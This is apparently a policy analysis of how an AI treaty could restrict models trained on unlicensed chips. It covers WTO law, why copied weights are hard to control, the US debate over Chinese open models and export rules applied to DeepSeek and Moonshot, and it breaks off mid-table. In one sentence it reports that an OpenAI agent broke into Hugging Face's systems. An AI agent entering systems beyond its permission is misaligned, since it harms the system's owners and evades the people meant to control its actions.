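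*Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first WTO ruling on the security exception. Ukraine complained that Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia replied that only it could judge its security interests. The panel disagreed and decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It held that ordinary political or economic differences did not count as one, but that the conflict between the two countries did. Russia then had wide freedom to choose its response, as long as the response had a plausible connection with its security, and it won because its restrictions met that test.

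In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States in disputes brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey over its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States had defended the tariffs by pointing to excess production around the world. The panels held that an emergency had to be at least comparable to war in how gravely it affected international relations, and that excess production did not meet that test. The United States rejected the rulings.

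A standing ban on models from every non-party would be hard to defend on this basis, because it would also cover friendly countries with which the parties had no crisis. A temporary ban on one country's models during a confrontation over a dangerous training run would be much easier to defend. The argument about military supplies applies more naturally to restricting chip exports than to banning a civilian model, such as one that sorts invoices.

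### What happens after a ruling

A complaint first goes to a panel, and the loser can appeal to the Appellate Body. The United States blocked new appointments to that body, which has had too few judges to hear new appeals since December 2019. A losing government can therefore stop a panel's report from becoming binding by appealing it, as the United States did with the steel rulings. Governments could change the system, but Trade β Blog found no real progress in the autumn 2026 talks on WTO reform.

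The consequences depend on which countries are in the dispute. The EU, China, Japan, Brazil and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. If the EU banned a Chinese model, China could obtain a binding ruling and eventually permission to retaliate. If the United States banned the model and lost the case, it could appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

China could still retaliate without permission, and a panel report against the ban would help it justify doing so. Governments deciding whether to join the AI treaty might also hesitate if a panel had found its main trade measure illegal. The parties therefore have good reasons to design a lawful rule even if nobody can force them to.

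### How the ozone and diamond schemes avoided a dispute

No country brought a GATT or WTO complaint about the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. A GATT legal expert who advised the negotiators thought the exceptions could cover the bans. The exemption for non-parties that proved they followed the same controls also helped to satisfy the chapeau, because the bans then treated countries differently for an environmental reason and not merely because they had failed to sign.

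An AI treaty could copy this by exempting any non-party that enforces equivalent compute limits and admits inspectors. That would not help a developer that obeys the limits in a country that refuses these terms, so the treaty would also need a separate route for individual developers, like the one for individual shipments of shrimp. The ozone treaty also had few potential complainants left once nearly every country had joined, and an AI treaty cannot count on such wide membership.

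In 2003, WTO members granted a waiver that explicitly allowed participants in the Kimberley Process to ban trade in rough diamonds with non-participants, and they have since extended it. A waiver lasts for a limited time and formally requires approval by three quarters of the members, or 125 of 166, though in practice members decide by consensus.

Few governments wanted to defend the sale of diamonds by rebel armies, but a country with a large AI industry would have strong reason to block a waiver allowing restrictions on its own models. Two objections were enough to block the moratorium in Yaoundé. A waiver is therefore most realistic if the leading AI countries have already joined the treaty.

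### The EU's carbon border levy

The largest current measure based on production methods is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which entered its full phase in January 2026. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Factories in the EU already pay for their emissions, and the levy is meant to charge importers the same price. Before deductions, the calculation is:

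charge = tonnes imported × emissions per tonne × EU carbon price

The EU subtracts any carbon price the producer has paid abroad, and adjusts the charge while European factories still receive some free permits. Importers will buy the first certificates in February 2027, for goods they imported in 2026.

An importer can use the factory's own emissions if an accredited verifier has checked them. Otherwise the EU applies a default value, normally an average for the exporting country plus a mark-up. For most goods the mark-up is 10 per cent in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027 and 30 per cent from 2028.

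Suppose an importer brings in 100 tonnes of steel from a factory that emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the carbon price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. With verified emissions data, the charge is €16,000 before deductions. Without it, the charge is based on a default value. If the country's average is 2.5 tonnes, the 2026 default is 2.75 tonnes and the charge is €22,000. Providing the data would save €6,000, a much stronger incentive than the six cents at stake in the American tax on a VCR.

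Russia began a WTO complaint about the levy in May 2025, and India and China have criticised it repeatedly. Opponents mainly argue that it treats identical steel differently, imposes European climate policy on poorer countries and burdens their exporters with paperwork. The EU replies that its own factories pay the same carbon price, that the levy depends on each factory's emissions rather than its nationality, and that importers get credit for carbon prices paid elsewhere. No WTO tribunal has ruled on the levy.

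The Superfund report supports charging imports what domestic producers pay. The mark-ups look harder to defend, because when producers cannot supply verified data, they deliberately raise the charge above the average. The EU can argue that anyone can avoid the mark-ups by providing evidence, but the Superfund panel did not accept that defence for the 5 per cent penalty.

An AI treaty could copy the EU's use of verified data from individual sites and its exemption for small importers, who owe nothing on up to 50 tonnes a year of most covered goods. The equal charge would be harder to copy, because carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while the treaty's objection to a smuggled chip depends on who was allowed to have it.

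### Ranking the designs by legal risk

The table lists the designs from lowest to highest risk. It assumes there is no international emergency, because in an emergency the security exception could protect even the designs near the bottom.

| Rank | Design | Main reason for its position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any restriction covered by a WTO waiver | The waiver suspends the rules, but one determined opponent can block it |
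| 2 | A label naming the training chips, required from every seller | All models stay on sale, and the United States eventually won over its dolphin-safe label |
| 3 | A compute tax on all models, domestic and foreign | Superfund supports equal taxes, but the position on taxing machinery is unsettled |
| 4 | A ban on hosting any model trained on unlicensed chips, with licences open to developers everywhere | It resembles the revised shrimp rule, but the parties must prove that it is necessary |
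| 5 | A ban or duty on non-parties' models, with exemptions for countries and developers that comply | It breaks most-favoured nation on its face and depends entirely on the exceptions |
| 6 | The same ban, with every large model from a non-party presumed restricted | Lawful developers that cannot get evidence lose their market |
| 7 | A ban on all models from non-parties, with no exemptions | It repeats the main faults of the first shrimp rule |
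| 8 | A ban on ordinary goods made with non-parties' AI | A pump is plainly a good, and its link to any danger from AI is remote |

If a treaty's drafters want to keep restricted models off the market and cannot get a waiver, they should choose the hosting ban that applies to developers everywhere. If the treaty also presumes a breach by some non-party developers, it should entitle those developers to written reasons and a hearing.

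## Enforcing the rule once weights can be copied freely

A hosting ban applies to companies, but people can share the weights without any company's help. Customs officers can't stop a file that arrives over an ordinary internet connection.

### Why a border check fails

The size of a model's file depends on how many bits store each parameter:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

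The table applies this to three Chinese open-weight models. The last column shows how many H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, are needed just to hold the weights.

| Model and storage format | File size | Download at 100 megabits per second | Download at 1 gigabit per second | H100s to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 4 bits | 16 gigabytes | 22 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8 bits | 671 gigabytes | 15 hours | 1.5 hours | 9 |
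| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 31 hours | 3 hours | 18 |
| Kimi K3, 8 bits | 2.8 terabytes | 62 hours | 6 hours | 35 |

Websites encrypt nearly all their traffic, so a network operator can see how much data a customer receives and from which address, but not what the data is. The smaller version of Kimi K3 is about as much data as 470 hours of high-definition video, and would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

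A government can block the best-known download sites, but other sites host mirrors, which are full copies of the files. China has blocked Hugging Face, the largest model repository, since 2023, and Chinese developers use mirrors instead.

A filter that looks for a file's hash is easy to defeat. Changing one of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters gives the file a new hash without noticeably affecting the model's answers. Lineage tests can still recognise such a copy, even under a new name, but they require access to the weights. An official can demand the weights from a host but can't read them in an encrypted download.

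Running a large model is much harder than copying it. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so Kimi K3 would need at least three servers, or about $750,000 of chips at the price Scher and colleagues give. Most people who want to use the model will therefore go to a company that runs it for them.

A hosting ban would do little to stop people using small models at home. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens, which would put Qwen3-32B's training compute at roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as DeepSeek-V3's. That is well above a treaty threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, yet a compressed copy of the model runs on one good gaming card.

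### Earlier attempts to control files

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him. Meanwhile, supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

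The rules had much more effect on large companies. Until about 2000, Netscape and Microsoft gave most foreign customers browsers with 40-bit encryption keys, while Americans could have 128-bit ones. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1995, a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days. Foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get PGP, but most people used whatever came with their browser. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys.

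Film studios had a similar experience with DeCSS, a 1999 program that removed the copy protection on DVDs. They won a court order against a hacker magazine that had posted it, but supporters printed the code on T-shirts and the program stayed easy to find. The studios had more success against companies. In 2009 a judge stopped RealNetworks from selling a program that copied DVDs to a computer.

In May 2013 the group Defense Distributed posted files for a plastic gun that anyone with a 3D printer could make. The State Department ordered the group to remove them, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. A later rule requires a licence to post such files openly, but copies still circulate.

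The closest precedent is the leak of Meta's LLaMA models. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted them as a torrent. Downloaders of a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but hobbyists were soon running the smallest model on laptops.

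Most businesses stayed away from the leaked weights because the licence did not allow commercial use. Several groups trained replacements that companies could use, and in July Meta released Llama 2 with a licence that allowed most commercial uses. The restriction had failed to stop the file from spreading in the first week, but it kept most businesses away for about five months.

In all these cases, companies with property and a reputation to lose mostly obeyed, while private copies survived. That is a fairly good result for a treaty meant to protect complying developers from competition, since large customers provide most of the income, but a poor one for a treaty meant to keep dangerous models from criminals. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek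 model. A hosting ban would not have removed the attacker's copy.

### Published material and free speech

American export law exempts published material for constitutional as well as practical reasons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this exemption to one in sanctions law and explains that both reflect the First Amendment's protection of access to information.

The best-known court case on the subject is *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm, but the State Department refused permission for the source code and the academic paper describing it. An appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as economists use graphs. It then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government let Bernstein post the work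 before the court could rule again.

The opinion has no legal force, but other courts have followed its reasoning. But the protection has limits. In the DeCSS case, the court accepted that the code was speech and still upheld the order to remove it, because the order targeted what the program did.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights deserve less First Amendment protection than source code. Programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, but even an expert cannot read a model's billions of weights, which mainly serve to make a machine work. Rozenshtein allows exceptions, such as when somebody publishes weights as a protest or when a restriction stops people from using a model at all. Civil-society groups and academics had warned the government that courts might interpret this protection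 more broadly.

The best argument for the broader view is that researchers learn from weights. DePue's study of training chips is an example, although it took trillions of computer comparisons, which is not much like ordinary reading. Either way, a treaty should let researchers keep restricted weights, because inspectors and independent laboratories need them to identify chips and trace derivative models.

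An import rule could also conflict with Americans' right to receive publications from abroad. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using emergency powers over foreign trade to restrict "informational materials", including imports. Two federal courts relied on it in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok.

In 2024 Congress passed a law on TikTok that fines app stores and hosting companies but not users, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Apple and Google removed the app from their American stores, though people who already had it could soon use it again. President Trump then told officials not to enforce the law, and the app returned to the stores in February. An act of Congress that applied an AI treaty to hosts would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a presidential order, but it would still work only if the government were willing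 to enforce it.

### Where a rule can still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if governments apply them at the right points. The table lists the main points where governments could apply an import rule.

| Point of control | Who has to obey | How officials would find a breach | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repositories | Sites that store weights for download | Search the site, then compare weights | Foreign mirrors, torrents and private copies |
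| Cloud inference | Companies that run the model and sell its answers | Read price lists, send test questions, inspect servers | Hosts abroad and customers who load the file on rented servers |
| The developer's paid interface | The developer, resellers and payment companies | Make test purchases and follow payments | Resellers that hide the source |
| Government purchasing | Suppliers to public bodies | Require declarations and audit contracts | All purely private use |
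| Business users | Companies above a certain size | Demand lists of models, interview staff | Small firms and models inside other companies' products |
| Disclosure duty | Companies that use or sell models | Compare public statements with internal records | Companies that don't know what they are using |
| Sanctions on the developer | Banks, customers and suppliers | Check payment and shipping records | Free downloads, which involve no payment |

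Companies that sell a model's answers are the easiest to find, because they have to advertise. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes this argument about models that fail safety tests. It says that people mostly get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Opponents of a ban object that criminals would simply download the files. MacCarthy replies that a ban would leave an underground market, as bans on guns do, but ordinary companies would avoid that market.

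MacCarthy accepts that companies and customers abroad would remain out of reach, and proposes cooperation with China. Cooperation may be realistic for models that both governments consider dangerous, but it is much less likely for models restricted only because a Chinese company trained them on the wrong chips.

Enforcement also has a gap inside the treaty countries. A cloud company that rents out bare servers knows that a customer has 24 H100s but may not know which model the customer has loaded. The treaty could require customers of that size to declare their models, with spot checks on a few of them.

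Fine-tuned versions of a restricted model are easy to find in a repository at first, because uploaders usually name the base model for other users who want to know. If naming a restricted base model led to removal, many uploaders would stop naming it, and the repository would have to compare weights to find their models.

The main problem for business users is knowing which models they have. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* advises companies to keep an inventory of base models and fine-tuned versions, including those still in testing. A treaty could require such an inventory from large companies, but it would include models inside suppliers' products only if the suppliers disclosed them.

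Companies would also need time to switch. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarizes part of the House committees' report, reports that the delivery company DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families to significant use. DoorDash defined significant use as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. It said it could move most uses almost immediately, but that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months. A treaty could reasonably give hosts a month to stop taking new customers and existing business users six months to change models.

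### Whose income is lost

When the weights are free, much of the loss from closing a market falls on companies other than the developer. Suppose customers in the treaty countries spend $1 million a month using a Chinese model, and any licence fee is 10 per cent of sales.

| How customers use the model | Developer's monthly loss from a ban | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|
| On their own servers, free of charge | $0 | The customers, who have to switch |
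| Through a local host that pays no fee | $0 | The host, up to $1 million in sales |
| Through a local host that pays the fee | $100,000 | The host, up to $900,000 after the fee |
| Through the developer's own interface | $1 million | Mainly the customers, who have to switch |

Airbnb belongs in one of the first two rows. It runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the servers of American providers, and one of its assistants handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report says that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. A ban would have cost Airbnb and its providers money without reducing Alibaba's income from this use.

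Newer licences that require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements would move more customers into the third row. The treaty could then take away more income, and officials could see from the contracts who was using the model. Anysphere's use of Kimi K2.5 under a commercial partnership is already close to this.

Some developers may not mind losing foreign customers much. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidised computing. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. A company in that position could lose some foreign customers and still sell all its capacity. However, a hosting ban would still reduce the influence and future customers that a developer gains from free models.

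### The American debate over Chinese models

The United States spent the second half of 2026 arguing about several of these measures. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in mid-July revived proposals that officials had considered the year before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four:

- put several Chinese developers on the Entity List;
- publish a security warning about Chinese models;
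- let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches;
- use powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

Other officials had blocked these plans because they feared harming innovation. According to Malay Mail (2026), there was still no decision on DeepSeek in June 2026, more than a year after the Commerce Department considered listing it.

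An American company can still download an open model after its developer is added to the Entity List. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) confirm that a listing triggers only export licence rules, so the company needs a licence to send controlled items to the developer. The threat of a listing is therefore less relevant to open models than Axios suggests when it describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access.

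Zhipu is already on the list. Hugging Face nevertheless used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 in its defence when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July, according to ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). A listing can still discourage cautious companies from using a developer's models, and it makes it harder for the developer to buy American chips and software.

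Treasury sanctions could also block payments. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration might use them against Chinese companies guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. Sanctions would affect paid interfaces and licence fees, but the Berman Amendment might protect free downloads.

Making hosts liable for the models they offer would be more effective. No host can guarantee that a model of this size is secure, so a strict rule on security would work much like a ban. A similar rule for chips would penalize hosts if a model later turned out to be restricted. It would also deter them from offering lawful models whose developers could not prove which chips they had used. Officially notifying hosts which models are restricted would avoid this.

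In the following months the administration did publish a warning. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about large-scale distillation by six leading Chinese developers, according to Bot Mutiny. The administration adopted none of the binding measures. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House's voluntary framework for testing new models explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. By mid-October there had been no new listing, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, and Congress was concentrating on government purchasing:

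- The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would cover ten named developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It would also cover models "substantially derived" from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

Neither was law at that point. A purchasing rule can affect private customers too, because a software company may not want to maintain separate versions for the government and everyone else. The Senate's wording would leave officials to decide how much derivation is "substantial".

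On 18 November, Reuters reported a milder idea in a story the Jerusalem Post ran as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Three people said that companies such as Airbnb might have to list on their websites the Chinese models they use. The aim was to discourage use of these models without angering industry or Beijing. Airbnb said it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran the few Chinese ones through approved American providers.

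Airbnb can disclose who developed a model, but it has no way of knowing which chips trained it. The other American proposals also mostly sort models by the developer's country or name. Officials can apply such tests to a published model without any technical evidence, which is a practical advantage over a chip rule. But these tests treat a Chinese developer that used only lawful chips as badly as one that used smuggled ones.

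The two House committees published their joint report on 20 November. The investigation examined the origin, data and training of Chinese AI models, and how companies acquire them (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). The report found that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year. Its 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contracts and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

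The committees compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. The comparison fits the slow official response but fits the cost less well, since DoorDash expects to replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. The report's own account of Composer 2 is a better warning, because the public learned of the model's origin only after an outside developer identified its base model.

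### The case against a ban

American technology companies led the opposition. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Many of them have an interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more companies run their own models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading developers of closed models of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

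The critics' most practical argument is that American companies lack a good substitute. The best American open model came tenth in the ranking that the House committees used, behind six Chinese ones. The committees' chairmen seem to agree, because they also asked President Trump to give American developers of open models access to government computing power, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. An AI treaty would face a harder version of this problem, since its own compute limits would make the substitutes harder to develop.

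Researchers would also lose tools that their foreign colleagues kept. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) rejects both a ban and a policy of ignoring the risks.

Chinese commentators mostly argued that a ban would not work. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, Zhang (2026) quotes the trade researcher Zhou Mi as saying that restrictions would be hard to enforce and that China's AI development does not depend entirely on American computing power. The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in discouraging a ban. Even so, a ban is hard to enforce when weights can be copied freely, though this applies more to private users than to Airbnb or Amazon.

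China might restrict the models itself. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering export limits on AI technology, including open weights. If the strongest Chinese models stayed closed, a treaty would give more control over who could use them, because foreign customers would have to buy access from the developer or an authorised host.

No federal ban on private use, new listing of a major model developer or disclosure rule seems to have followed the House report by early December, but the 19 November rule on renting chips did take effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the companies' plans, that the rule could delay Zhipu's next large model until 2027. They also said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases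 to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. These are anonymous forecasts made within a week of the rule, and Zhipu has already released a smaller model that it says matches much larger ones. But such a delay would affect every later copy of the model, including copies that no host or customs officer would see.

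## Running the procedure on DeepSeek and other Chinese models

An official judging a real model needs to know which chips its developer used and whether that use was legal. The public evidence about which chips DeepSeek and Moonshot used is now fairly good. Whether the use was legal depends mostly on whether the developer bought or rented the chips.

### DeepSeek's chips from V3 to V4

DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia could sell that chip in China without a licence until late October 2023, when the US government applied the tighter limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to the H800, ahead of their effective date of 17 November. American law did not make Chinese companies give up chips they already owned, so DeepSeek could lawfully train V3 on any H800s it had bought before then. Nvidia said in 2025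 that DeepSeek had acquired its H800s lawfully, though as the manufacturer it had an interest in saying so.

The argument about what DeepSeek proved began when it released R1 on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on mathematics and programming tests. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day. Many commentators concluded that chip controls had failed, since a Chinese company had nearly caught up using weakened chips and a training run that cost less than $6 million.

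Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, replied that V3's cost was roughly in line with the general fall in training costs. He also pointed out that DeepSeek had far more chips than one training run needed. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including some 10,000 H100s, which required a licence to ship to China.

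R1 was weak evidence for either side. To comply with the 2022 limits, Nvidia had slowed the connections between H800s, but each chip still calculated about as fast as an H100. R1 therefore mainly showed that BIS had set its first limits badly, and BIS had already changed them more than a year earlier.

If a treaty followed the EU in treating a developer's further training as part of the same model, R1 would have the same status as V3 and would not need its own test. DeepSeek later reported that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, or 5.5 per cent of the time it gave for the main part of V3's training.

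The smuggling allegations concern other chips. In June 2025, a US official said that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get more. A press report that December, which China Money Network summarises, said DeepSeek had built its next model with thousands of chips dismantled abroad and brought into China. DeepSeek did not respond. Nvidia said at the time that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it.

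Early in 2026, a US official said DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That would almost certainly mean a supplier had broken US law, because shipping Blackwells to China requires a licence and nobody has reported one. The government published no evidence. DeepSeek released V4 that April, and its weights later turned out to match Blackwell, which supports the official's claim about the type of chip but not about the location.

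Huawei's part in V4 is harder to establish. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but had run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training, keeping Ascend chips for running the model. When V4 came out, Huawei announced that its Ascend systems could run it, but that is irrelevant to a rule about training. An official can tell from the weights only which chips V4 started on, and would need the training logs to find out whether Ascend chips were used in any of the training.

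### Moonshot and the servers in Thailand

Moonshot disclosed using H800s for Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. Unemployment Labs' list of models shows no such disclosure for Kimi K3, released in July 2026. That month the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", likely for training. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that he accused the company of breaking US export rules.

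K3's weights match the GB200 and GB300, which leave the same pattern. DePue published that finding almost four months after Kratsios named the GB300. It is useful support for Kratsios's claim because DePue worked from the weights alone, while Kratsios presumably relied on intelligence or company records.

According to a forecast in The Business Times, the time between Moonshot's releases could double without overseas computing power. This also suggests that the company depends on foreign data centres, which fits the claim about Thailand but does not show that Moonshot trained K3 there.

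Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, by contrast, wanted the United States to embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it, according to Stan. Huang had also warned that export controls encourage Chinese companies to develop competing chips. Nvidia would gain from looser controls, but his warning may still be right.

Kratsios's sentence contains two legally distinct accusations. If Moonshot acquired GB300 servers, its supplier needed a licence wherever the servers were located. If Moonshot only rented time on a Thai company's servers, the supplier probably did not need one in July 2026, though K3's weights would be the same in either case.

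### When a controlled chip can be used lawfully

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for an office in another country. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy H100s from an exporter without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed the requirement in May, after exporters had asked whether it survived the end of the AI Diffusion Rule.

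It could rent them from somebody else. Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. The main exceptions were for customers the supplier knew to be working on weapons or military intelligence, but an ordinary AI company could rent as many chips as it could pay for.

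Critics of the arrangement described the law the same way. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) quotes Representative Michael Lawler telling Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access. Lawler's bill to change this passed the House but not the Senate.

The table summarises the position before and after BIS changed it in November 2026.

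| How a Chinese company gets computing power | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps using H800s that it bought before the 2023 change | Lawful | Lawful |
| Buys H200s for use in China | Supplier needs a licence, with case-by-case review from January 2026 | The same |
| Buys Blackwell chips for use in China | Supplier needs a licence and should expect a refusal | The same |
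| Buys either chip for a subsidiary abroad | Supplier needs a licence and should expect a refusal | The same |
| Rents a few hundred H100s in a foreign data centre | Usually lawful without a licence | Usually still lawful |
| Rents thousands of H100s in a foreign data centre | Usually lawful without a licence | Supplier needs a licence |

One company can appear in several of these rows. Singapore-based Megaspeed supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, which was usually lawful. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would be illegal. Tang reports that Singapore has investigated whether the company made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia has begun its own inquiry. An official who knew only that a model's developer was a Megaspeed customer would not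 know which kind of transaction had supplied the chips.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case. A data centre that already served such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it may face export restrictions.

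"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure in which an H100 scores about 15,800. The limit in H100s is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A B200 scores about 36,000, so the limit is about 330 B200s. DeepSeek-V3's cluster would have been almost three times the limit. A cluster of 2,000 B200s, the low end of the best estimate for K3, would be six times the limit.

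The limit still leaves room for large models. At the efficiency of V3's training, 760 H100s can do about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, twice the treaty threshold used here. A Chinese company that stayed just below the limit could repeat V3's training in about five months. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the working figure for K3, would take about 15 months, which is too slow for a company that hopes to release a major model every six months.

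Spreading a training run over several sites would probably not avoid the requirement. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if they are networked to share work as a unified whole. The requirement also applies when a centre changes its customers after the chips arrive, and it covers American chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of the equipment's value.

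The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which could give a firm such as ByteDance a reason to say its clusters run such systems. A separate part of the rule requires licences to export chips to the five countries that BIS named as diversion risks, including Malaysia and Thailand. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies headquartered in the United States avoid that requirement if they file monthly reports.

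BIS also threatens import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, but not against models. If a Chinese company trains a model on unlawfully rented chips next year, that model can still enter the United States freely.

The rule does not clearly settle the status of older rentals. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. This suggests that the older rentals were legal, since a loophole is normally something the law allows. But Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also makes what the firm calls "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements. A treaty authority should therefore not assume that every rental before November 2026 was legal under American law.

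### H200s sold with a licence

Chinese companies could also get a powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, with the US government's permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have slow enough memory. The H200 has the same score as an H100 and qualifies, but the B200 does not.

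The January rule came with conditions:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers.
- The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their own chips.
- The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment.

The US government also takes 25 per cent of the sales. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible, but they then grew quickly. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reports $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $31,000 a chip, the H100 price used earlier, that would be roughly 77,000 chips, or 37 clusters the size of V3's.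 In November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and planned no more, but did not explain why.

The licensed chips complicate the procedure, because an official cannot tell from a model's weights whether it was trained on them or on other Hoppers. From 2026 onwards, a Hopper match alone is therefore little reason for suspicion. The licence records would show which companies received H200s, but not which models those companies trained on them.

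### Five models under the treaty definition

Suppose a treaty that included the United States but not China had taken effect on 1 January 2024. It would restrict any model trained after that date with more than 10²⁴ FLOP on chips scoring at least 4,800, if the developer held or rented the chips without a licence from a party to the treaty. The only Western product among the five cases below is Anysphere's Composer 2.5, which is based on Kimi K2.5.

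| Model | Does it meet the definition? | Main evidence | How sure is it? | What would a ban change? |
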